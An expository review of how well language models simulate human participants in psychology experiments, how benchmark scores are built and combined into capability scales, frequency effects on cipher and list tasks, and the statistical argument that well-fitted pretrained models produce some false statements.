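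Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. In a comparison of 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On the most divisive questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

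Their explanation uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. Minimising it in pretraining preserves minority answers, like Sydney in the Canberra example. Post-training with rewards minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises the model for giving probability to answers that the target makes unlikely. The model can then concentrate its probability on one highly rewarded answer and drop the rest.

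However, the base and tuned models differed both in their training and in how their answers were collected. The researchers took the base models' probabilities directly from their next-token predictions, but asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for the other, because this gave better results. A tuned model with a high score has therefore predicted how a group would answer, rather than answered like a member of it. This would also help explain why, across eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (0.94), and much less with scores on competition mathematics (0.48).

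Predictions also got worse when the prompt named a narrower group, by about 1 point for groups defined by gender and 10 points for groups defined by how religious people were. Hu and his co-authors picked questions on which groups differ most, so these losses are probably near the upper limit.

### Centaur

Researchers can train a model on records of what people did instead of prompting it to act like a person. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. Each transcript gives the instructions and then everything one participant saw and chose, in order. The researchers created Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on these transcripts. They used the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining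 but counted it only on the participants' choices. They left the original model unchanged and trained a small set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size.

They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101, and compared it with Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The figures are the average loss per choice in nats, so lower is better:

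| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third machine added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. The comparison puts the specialised models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each participant separately, and here one set of parameters was used for all participants.

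A model can fit Psych-101 with far fewer than 70 billion parameters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters and found that size did not limit prediction within the dataset. Larger models did transfer better to other experiments, which fits the idea that knowledge gained from ordinary text helps a model most when the task is unfamiliar.

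Transfer also has limits. Centaur scored 8.54 on SimBench, which was better than the base Llama model but worse than the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama, which scored 16.56. Centaur did relatively well on questions that divide people, while the instruction-tuned model did relatively well on questions where people agree.

### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

In the tests in the table, Centaur predicts each choice from a real participant's earlier ones. When it simulates a participant, it has to continue from its own choices instead. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a rule that usually repeats the last choice to show how much this can matter. Suppose a participant plays one slot machine for 50 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying and moves to the other. The rule predicts nearly every choice correctly,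 since the participant switches only once. But when the rule plays by itself, it doesn't respond when the payouts change.

Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In the researchers' version of the game, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after round 50. Centaur predicted a learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it never left the first machine in some runs. Llama's own play looked more like the learner's. This test shows that a model can predict a player's choices well and still play differently on its own. It is weaker evidence of a departure from human behaviour, because the learner was a simple computer model rather than a person.

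Namazova and her co-authors used data from people for their other two tests. In the horizon task, participants have either one or six free choices between two slot machines, and they explore more when they have six. Centaur didn't reproduce this difference. It also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting task where the sorting rule changes without warning. This task was not in its training data.

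Binz and colleagues had anticipated the objection in their original paper and let Centaur play the horizon task alone. It earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a simulated participant is of limited use to a psychologist if it matches people's total winnings but not the effect the task was designed to detect.

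Other critics asked whether Centaur uses the task instructions at all. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) took Centaur's four best tasks and replaced the instructions with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When everything except the choices was removed, it beat them on two. The paper concludes that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers, and does not truly understand the instructions.

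The test with the letter J seems weak evidence for that conclusion. The researchers scored Centaur on what the participants had chosen, and the transcript clearly showed that they were not choosing J every time. A good predictor should disregard the instruction to always choose J in that case. The result for the choices alone is more troubling, because it shows that a good score doesn't require any knowledge of the task. Centaur still did best with the original instructions, so it makes some use of them.

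Centaur and the people it was compared with may also have done different tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) points out that nobody had given people the text-only versions that Centaur reads. In the original experiments, people reacted to what was in front of them and had to remember what came before, while Centaur has the transcript in its prompt. O'Grady (2025) reported for *Science* that critics found Centaur gives superhuman reaction times and recalls far more digits than people can. Having the transcript in its prompt could explain the digit recall. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the basic limits of human cognition, and that successful prediction wouldn't explain human behaviour anyway. The second point matters for psychology as a science, but a simulation can be useful without explaining anything.

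Binz and many of the same researchers returned to the subject in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), using a larger dataset called Psych-201. It has 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They report that Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did on new tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, though they do not answer the critics point by point. This result supports the claim that Centaur generalises, but it comes from another test of predicting the next response, so the problem of independent play remains.

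Most of that paper concerns ordinary models. Base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, whether the post-training was instruction tuning, training in reasoning or training on images. The average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations. In the Qwen family, however, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The post-trained models also picked the human response less often, so greater confidence in one answer can't be the only cause. Large instruction-tuned models beat base models on SimBench, but that test measures how well a model estimates what percentage of a group will choose each option. A model can get better at this while getting worse at responding like a participant.

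### From groups to individuals

A common way to make a model imitate a particular person is to describe that person in the prompt. Binz and his co-authors added each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, when available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. These details hardly changed how well the models predicted individual responses, even in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

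Past behaviour is more informative. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 601 people each do tasks from two of four categories: slot machines, trade-offs such as risk against reward, learning patterns, and social decisions such as how to share money. Centaur could not learn how a person's behaviour in one task relates to their behaviour in another, because its training data, Psych-101, doesn't link the same person across experiments. The researchers trained a new model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

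Cross-Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than two Qwen3 base models and a version of Centaur, but the size of the gain depended on the task. When the earlier task came from a different category, Cross-Centaur's loss on slot-machine choices was 0.787 nats, compared with 0.865 for the better base model, so it gave the actual choices about 8% more probability. On trade-offs the losses were 0.720 and 0.735, a gain of only 1.5%. Centaur did worse than the base model there, with a loss of 0.802. The improvement depended on seeing the same person's earlier choices, so the model learned something about individuals, though little in some tasks.

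### A simulated week at the office

Most of these tests involve short, separate choices, but Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whole working days in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*. They filmed a shared office for 43 hours over a week and sorted what people did into six activities, such as using a computer, talking or having a meal. They then used three language models to simulate eight-hour days for the five people they had observed most.

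Some of the simulated workers had only a name and pronouns. Others had a description written by the real person, a description based on the recordings, or two real days as examples. None of this made the simulated days very realistic. The researchers compared how simulated and real workers divided their time using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.21 for the simulated workers with only a name and pronouns, and 0.24 for those with self-written descriptions.

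The divergence fell to 0.01 when the simulation drew activities from statistics on how often each person did each activity, at what time of day and after which other activity. In one version the language model no longer chose the activities, so little of this result can be attributed to it. The researchers also took the statistics from the same recordings they used for scoring, which made a close match easier.

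Even then, the simulations got other aspects of the day wrong. The real workers changed activity about 27 times a day. The two simulations that used statistics made 32 to 38 more changes than that, and the others made 11 to 15 fewer. All the simulated workers also varied less from one day to the next than the real ones, and those based on statistics varied least. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled when the researchers averaged over the five people, so the simulated group looked more realistic than the individual workers in it. Five people in one office are too few to judge how well such simulations work in general, but they are enough to show that a match on one measure doesn't guarantee a match on the others.

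### When simulated participants count as evidence

Researchers who want to replace human participants with a model usually check that it reproduces some known results, then trust it on new questions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this heuristic validation and argue that it can't support firm conclusions about people. In the largest check they cite, covering 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a model produces a significant result for nearly every effect, its agreement with studies that found one is weak evidence that it reproduces human behaviour.

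A model's answers can replace people's only if the model has not trained on the experiments in question or on others of the kind the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, good results on familiar experiments would be weak evidence of how the model would perform on new ones. Researchers have difficulty checking what a model trained on when a company does not publish its training data. Only one of 53 studies in a review that Hullman and her co-authors cite had compared a model with people on new scenarios.

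The model's errors must also not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose that supporters of two political parties give the same amount to charity, but a model puts one party's donations £1 too high and the other's £1 too low. The errors average zero, but they create a false £2 difference between the parties. Such distortion can occur even when accuracy is high. In one simulation the paper describes, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

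Hullman and colleagues prefer to keep some real participants and use them to correct the model. They call this statistical calibration, which is different from the calibration of a model's confidence. For an average, a simple version is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f(\tilde X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-\hat f(X_i)\bigr).$$

The first term is the model's average answer over a large number $N$ of simulated cases. The second estimates the model's average error using $n$ real people whose answers $Y_i$ are known. If these people are a random sample of the relevant population, the correction removes the bias, whatever errors the model makes. A poor model only makes the estimate less precise. The method still needs real participants, and it may reduce the number needed only modestly when people's behaviour is hard to predict.

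Simulations need less justification when a researcher uses them only to decide what to test on people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) had AI agents develop theories from experiments on simulated participants, 25 per experiment, whose choices were generated by Centaur. The researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people and report that such theories can also hold for real people. If a theory fails at that stage, the researchers have mostly wasted effort rather than made a false claim about people.

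### Likeness is not correctness

Some SimBench questions have a correct answer, but models are still scored against the answers people gave. If 60% of people choose the right answer to a trivia question and 40% choose a particular wrong one, a model that is certain of the right answer has a distance of 0.40 from them. A model that gives each of the two answers a 50% probability has a distance of only 0.10. The accurate model is a much worse simulation of people, as is a model that recalls more digits than people do.

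Training on human text gives a model a broad likeness to people. Base models predicted people's responses across the hundreds of experiments in Psych-201 without any training on psychology data, and newer ones generally did it better. But developers of assistants usually want correct answers, and they train the models further to give them. In Psych-201, this later training made models less like people, most of all in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and his co-authors suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them.

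## How one model's accuracy is scored across many tasks

Researchers test whether a model is right, rather than whether it resembles people, by comparing its answers with an answer key. A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule. Most claims that one model is more capable than another are based on benchmark scores.

### From a reply to a score

For each question, a researcher gives the model a prompt and passes the reply to a grader, usually a program, which returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If $g_i$ is the grade on question $i$, the accuracy on $n$ questions is

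$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i.$$

A model's average score on a short test is noisy. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 very hard science questions. If a model would get 80% of such questions right in the long run, its score on this test would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/198}$, or 2.8 percentage points, so a two-point lead over another model means little.

The choice of grader can matter much more than this. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 12, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 36% of ordinary messages exactly right in the best of three test conditions, but its character error rate was only 21%, meaning most of the letters were correct. Requiring an exact match is right for a password but probably too strict for a holiday greeting.

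Longer pieces of work have no single correct string to match. Two tests listed alongside *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge benchmark from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, use other criteria. One is graded on whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's code, and the other by checking the databases after the model has finished an office task. These methods come closer to measuring what users want than an answer key does, but they involve more judgement.

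### Many tasks for one model

Early benchmarks each covered one task, such as answering questions about a passage. Collections like SuperGLUE (2019) and BIG-bench (2022) later combined many tasks, but researchers still tested different models on different tasks. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that the average model had results on only 17.9% of the tests they considered central. The original papers on two major models, T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no test datasets in common.

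Their own suite, HELM, raised that coverage to 96.0%. They ran 30 models on 42 scenarios, where a scenario is a task in a particular domain and language, such as answering questions about news in English. On the 16 core scenarios, they also measured calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency wherever they could. Accuracy, robustness and fairness mostly rose together, though some models did much worse under harder conditions. A large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA scored 72.6% on questions about stories, but 38.9% when its answers also had to stay correct after small changes to the text, such as typos. More accurate models were worse calibrated on one test of common sense but better calibrated on a test of school science.

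HELM also showed that changing details of the prompt could move the same model's score from 30% to 80% on the same scenario. Liang and his co-authors therefore gave every model the same kind of prompt, with five worked examples. This makes the comparison fairer, but they accept that a model that does badly with their prompts may do well with others. All of these models are now outdated, and most were base models, whose scores suffer more from an unfamiliar format than those of today's assistants.

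A model may also have trained on the questions in a public suite. To study this, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) trained "cheating" models on the test questions of HELM-lite, a smaller version of HELM with ten scenarios ranging from translation to law. A high score from such a model would not be evidence of skill in law. One defence is to keep some questions private, as Artificial Analysis did with its knowledge test. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that the models had memorised the public ones.

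### Putting the scores on one scale

A model's score on a test depends partly on how hard the test is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on a practice version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. A plain average over whatever tests each model happened to take would therefore favour models that took easier ones.

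The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating how hard the tests are and how capable the models are at the same time. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper test separates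 models of similar capability well, and then soon becomes useless because they all pass it.

Before fitting the curves, Epoch rescales each score so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets 25%, so a raw score of 70% becomes $(70-25)/(100-25)=60\%$. When a model has several results on the same benchmark, such as from different levels of reasoning effort, the ECI uses the highest, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out. The ECI therefore reflects a model's performance under the best conditions tried, which may be better than what an ordinary user gets.

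When a model has been tested on more than one benchmark, its scores can be used to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. GPT-5 mini scored 78% on the school competition and 19% on FrontierMath. The formula therefore places its capability 1.27 units above the competition's difficulty and 1.45 units below FrontierMath's, where each unit is $1/\alpha_b$. If both tests had a slope $\alpha_b$ of 0.1, FrontierMath would be about 27 points harder than the competition. A new model that scored 50% on FrontierMath should then score about 94% on the competition, even if it had never been tested there. The real calculation does this for all models and benchmarks at once. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are poor measures of the gap between a model's capability and a test's difficulty.

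The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its results. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts the method to put AI agents and computer science research tasks on a common scale. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Ranking the agents by simple pass rate gives almost the same order. We would expect this when all the agents attempt the same tasks, since a common scale is most useful when they attempt different ones.

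### What it means that scores rise together

A formula with one capability number per model can fit well only if models that do better on one test usually do better on the others. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted an earlier version of the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Their capability estimates also predicted the length of task that models could complete in separate tests by the research organisation METR ($R^2=0.85$).

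A strong correlation between scores on different tasks, across several years of models, doesn't show that models have a single general ability, as some psychologists believe people do. Newer models are mostly larger, learn from more text and get more post-training, and each of these improves many skills at once. We'd therefore expect the correlation whether or not anything inside a model corresponds to a single overall score. Height and vocabulary also rise together among schoolchildren, because both increase with age. Ho and his co-authors say that one number can't really capture capability, and that they chose to use one for simplicity.

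The single number is also least informative for choosing between the leading models, which is what people most want to use it for. On that paper's scale, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, while the ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other. With gaps this small, the strengths of individual models can easily outweigh the difference in overall capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its overall number on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on tasks that combine text with other media.

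These departures from the prediction reflect real unevenness in a model's abilities, whereas a single capability number can explain GPT-5 mini's scores of 78% and 19% because the tests differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows some of this unevenness by keeping the estimated difficulties and recalculating each model's capability from its scores in one domain, such as mathematics.

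### Embers of autoregression

Companies' priorities can explain why a model is better at code than at pictures, but not why it can decode one cipher and fails on another that is no harder. For this we have to go back to the training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the published version of the work on ciphers mentioned earlier, derive their predictions from Bayes' rule:

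$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

When a model decodes a message, the first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common that answer is in English. Only one answer fits a cipher, so a perfect decoder would give every other answer a first factor of zero, and the second factor would not matter. A trained network's estimates are never that exact. In one test, the correct decoding ended with "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose GPT-4 estimated that "chanted" fit the coded text 20 times better, but that "changed" was 100 times more likely in that sentence. It would then rate the wrong word 5 times more probable overall. When McCoy and his co-authors put one unlikely word in an otherwise ordinary sentence,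 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

This explains the prediction about improbable answers. The prediction about rare tasks follows because the model will have seen too few examples to estimate the fit well. The researchers also expected rare inputs to cause errors, but only on tasks where the model needs experience of that particular input. They tested all three predictions on five models and eleven tasks.

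Accuracy depended heavily on how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. When it had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, its accuracy was 83% for likely answers and 2% for unlikely ones. Models counting the words in a list often did better when the correct number was a multiple of ten, since people write round numbers more often.

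To test the effect of rare tasks, McCoy and his co-authors paired each common task with a rare one that needs the same steps. The preprint, *Embers of Autoregression*, gives these results for GPT-4:

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a cipher with a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
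| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |

The common sum converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and Julius Caesar is said to have used a shift of 3. GPT-4 scored 82% at sorting numbers upwards and 80% at sorting them downwards, two orders that writers mention about equally often. This comparison is the best evidence against the possibility that the rare versions are harder in some way that people don't notice. At least one result doesn't readily fit the frequency explanation. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which was by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text had a different mix of documents from that web text.

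Rare inputs made little difference on most tasks. The main exception was giving a public figure's date of birth, where all five models did much worse on rarer names. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it depends on having seen that birthday in training, whereas it can reverse a list of words it has never seen.

When a model fails badly at a task, its answer can be entirely unrelated to the question. On a cipher with a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be, that is the question". In an example from *CipherBank* (2025), whose tests included the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the hidden text described a police sergeant and her patrol car, but the model answered with a flat at 123 Main St, New York, and the phone number 555-1234. In both cases, the models got almost no information from the coded text and gave very common English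 as the answer.

### Do reasoning models still do this?

McCoy and his co-authors claim only that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that models can't do them. They used plain prompts. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its accuracy considerably, but the same pattern remained. o1 was a better test because OpenAI had trained it to reason through problems before answering.

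*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, by the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports that o1-preview did far better than the earlier models on the rare tasks and scored about the same on the common and rare versions. Its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On the cipher, it ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable ones.

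The gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. With lists of words that all began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. On the unchanged acronym task, o1 got 100% of the common kind and 99.9% of the rare kind right, but it used far more tokens on the rare kind. Accuracy scores alone would not show this difference, because both were at or near 100%.

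These results are two years old, and the preview model is far behind current ones. GPT-4o, an even older model, was also more accurate on ordinary text in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, getting 36% of natural messages right and 20% of random strings. Current reasoning models probably make far fewer mistakes on short ciphers, and one that can run a Python program should make hardly any. It is unclear whether they are still less accurate when the right answer is improbable, on problems hard enough to show a difference. We expect some effect to remain for facts, since a model can't use reasoning to recover a birthday it never learned.

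### Tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum, so it no longer distinguishes them. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years. According to Ho and his co-authors, WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, was already saturated with OpenAI's o1 and o3. A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero, because the data can't show how much more capability a model would need. The same researchers think they overestimated the difficulty of their newest tests for this reason.

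Faulty questions can also make a test unreliable. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that always gives the true answer scores 95%. A model that scores 98% must have given some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because its training data included the key.

Benchmark makers now release revised versions of their tests. By October 2026, the catalogue from Artificial Analysis included a version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, with corrections to its instructions and test environments. The stated purpose was to make scores reflect the agents' capability rather than gaps in the environment. The catalogue also included a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which originally had 2,500. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from its own knowledge test, most models' scores fell although the models had not changed.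 A score is therefore comparable only with others from the same version of the test.

The settings also have to match, though they don't always matter much. On the revised knowledge test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly at one reasoning-effort setting and 67% at another. This difference is much smaller than the swing from 30% to 80% in HELM, but that swing came from changes in prompt wording, not effort. Extra effort also probably helps less with recalling facts than with problems that a model can solve in steps.

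### The same accuracy with different errors

The grader in the formula for accuracy gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". The knowledge test from Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so we can calculate how often a model answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%.

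Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate only over the questions a model did not get right. The two figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, and declined or partly answered the other 36%. Its accuracy was nine points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, but it gave fewer than a quarter as many wrong answers.

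If Gemini 4 Carbon had instead made up a false answer to each of those remaining questions, its share of wrong answers would have risen from 5% to 41%. Its accuracy would still have been 59%, so the same number would have gone into any combined scale built on accuracy.

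## Why a good text predictor states falsehoods: the statistical argument

A test that counts only right answers gives a model no reason to say "I don't know". But models already make things up after pretraining, before anyone has scored their answers. Mistakes in the training text explain part of this, since a model that fits the text well will sometimes repeat them, such as by naming Sydney as Australia's capital instead of Canberra. Kalai and Vempala argued that a base model would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer questions and can abstain.

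### Models that never err

The claim can't be true of every model. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes three that never err if their training text is free of errors. One always replies "I don't know". Another repeats its training text word for word. The third is a perfect predictor, which assigns every text its true probability and so gives zero probability to a falsehood that nobody writes.

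The model that abstains and the model that repeats are both very poor predictors of new text, and the perfect predictor would need an impractically large amount of data. The argument therefore concerns models that learn from a finite sample and fit the text well but not perfectly. New text will contain true statements that weren't in the sample. A model that fits new text well must therefore assign some probability to statements that weren't in the sample, and it may have no way to tell which of these are true.

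### From writing to judging

Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid text with the easier task of recognising it. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts, including "I don't know", and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The training text comes only from $V$. In the recognition test, half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are drawn uniformly at random from $E$, and each item must be labelled as valid or as an error.

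A language model can take this test without further training. We label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and call it an error otherwise. If $m$ is the share of items that this rule labels wrongly, then

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2m-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text written by the model is an error. The term $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the share of the model's writing that lies above the threshold and the share of the real text that does.

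Take a single stranger whose birthday is missing from the training data. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.5%. Suppose that people who write about this birthday always give the right date. The formula then works out as follows for four imaginary models:

| What the model replies | $2m$ | $\delta$ | Lowest error rate the formula allows | Actual error rate |
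|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right date every time | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" every time | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Any date, all equally likely | 1 | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The same wrong date every time | 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

The model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half the test. The model that always abstains does equally badly on the test, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will err. All of its output lies above the threshold and none of the real text does, so $\delta$ is 1. The last row shows that a model with a large $\delta$ may still be wrong every time, even though the formula no longer guarantees errors.

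### Why the formula holds

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the labelling rule's only mistakes are accepting errors as valid. Each such error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|E|$. The model therefore writes errors above the threshold at least twice as often as the rule makes mistakes there.

Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Real text makes up half the test, so doubling the rate of these mistakes gives the share of real text that lies below the threshold. The share of the model's output below the threshold differs from this by $\delta$. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only $|V|$ valid texts and the model gives each one below the threshold a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors. Adding the errors from above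 and below the threshold gives the formula.

Suppose 30% of real text consists of statements that each have a low probability under the model, such as who ate what for lunch. A calibrated model will also write such statements about 30% of the time. If the possible false statements of this kind vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all the improbable statements it writes will be false.

The proof doesn't depend on the type of network or on writing one token at a time. By the chain rule, predicting tokens and fitting whole documents are statistically the same objective. A sentence that begins "Kalai was born on" is hard to finish without giving a date, which may well add errors in practice, but the theorem holds without this effect.

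### Why pretraining makes $\delta$ small

Let $T$ be the set of texts above the threshold, $p(T)$ their share of real text and $\hat p(T)$ their share of the model's writing. Imagine multiplying the model's probability for every text in $T$ by a number $s$, then rescaling everything so that the total is 1 again. The cross-entropy loss per text becomes

$$L(s)=L(1)-p(T)\ln s+\ln\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr).$$

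At $s=1$, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this function is $\hat p(T)-p(T)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. If 60% of real texts and 70% of the model's own texts lie above the threshold, the slope is 0.1, so making $s$ slightly smaller than 1 lowers the loss. If training has reached a minimum, no such change can lower the loss, so $\delta$ is zero.

This assumes that the network can make such an adjustment and that training gets close to a minimum. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a large base model. The requirement is also weak, because the two shares only have to agree at one threshold. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would satisfy it, even though its probabilities would not distinguish true texts from false ones.

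The evidence from real models is somewhat indirect. Kalai and Vempala reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was better calibrated before post-training than after it, but the chart covers answers to a multiple-choice exam rather than the whole statements that the theorem is about. Calibration on single tokens wouldn't be enough evidence either. Kalai and Vempala observe that old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated in that sense and mostly produced gibberish.

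### Facts that appear once

The formula requires $m$, which Kalai and colleagues estimate for arbitrary facts by counting. The method comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next item drawn from a source will be one that has not appeared before. The estimate is the share of draws so far whose item has appeared exactly once.

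This works because an item that appears exactly once would be new if we removed it and drew it again. Suppose a log contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about someone mentioned only once. For those 20% of mentions, we could not have learned the date from the other 999. The chance that the next mention is about someone new is also about 20%. On average, the estimate is too high by at most one divided by the number of items.

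The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, applies this to training data. It is the share of the $N$ training examples that answer a question which no other example answers, and it leaves out abstentions. Kalai and colleagues assume that every question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of all the others. People either give that answer or say "I don't know". Under these assumptions, whatever the training method, the result satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99%:

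$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

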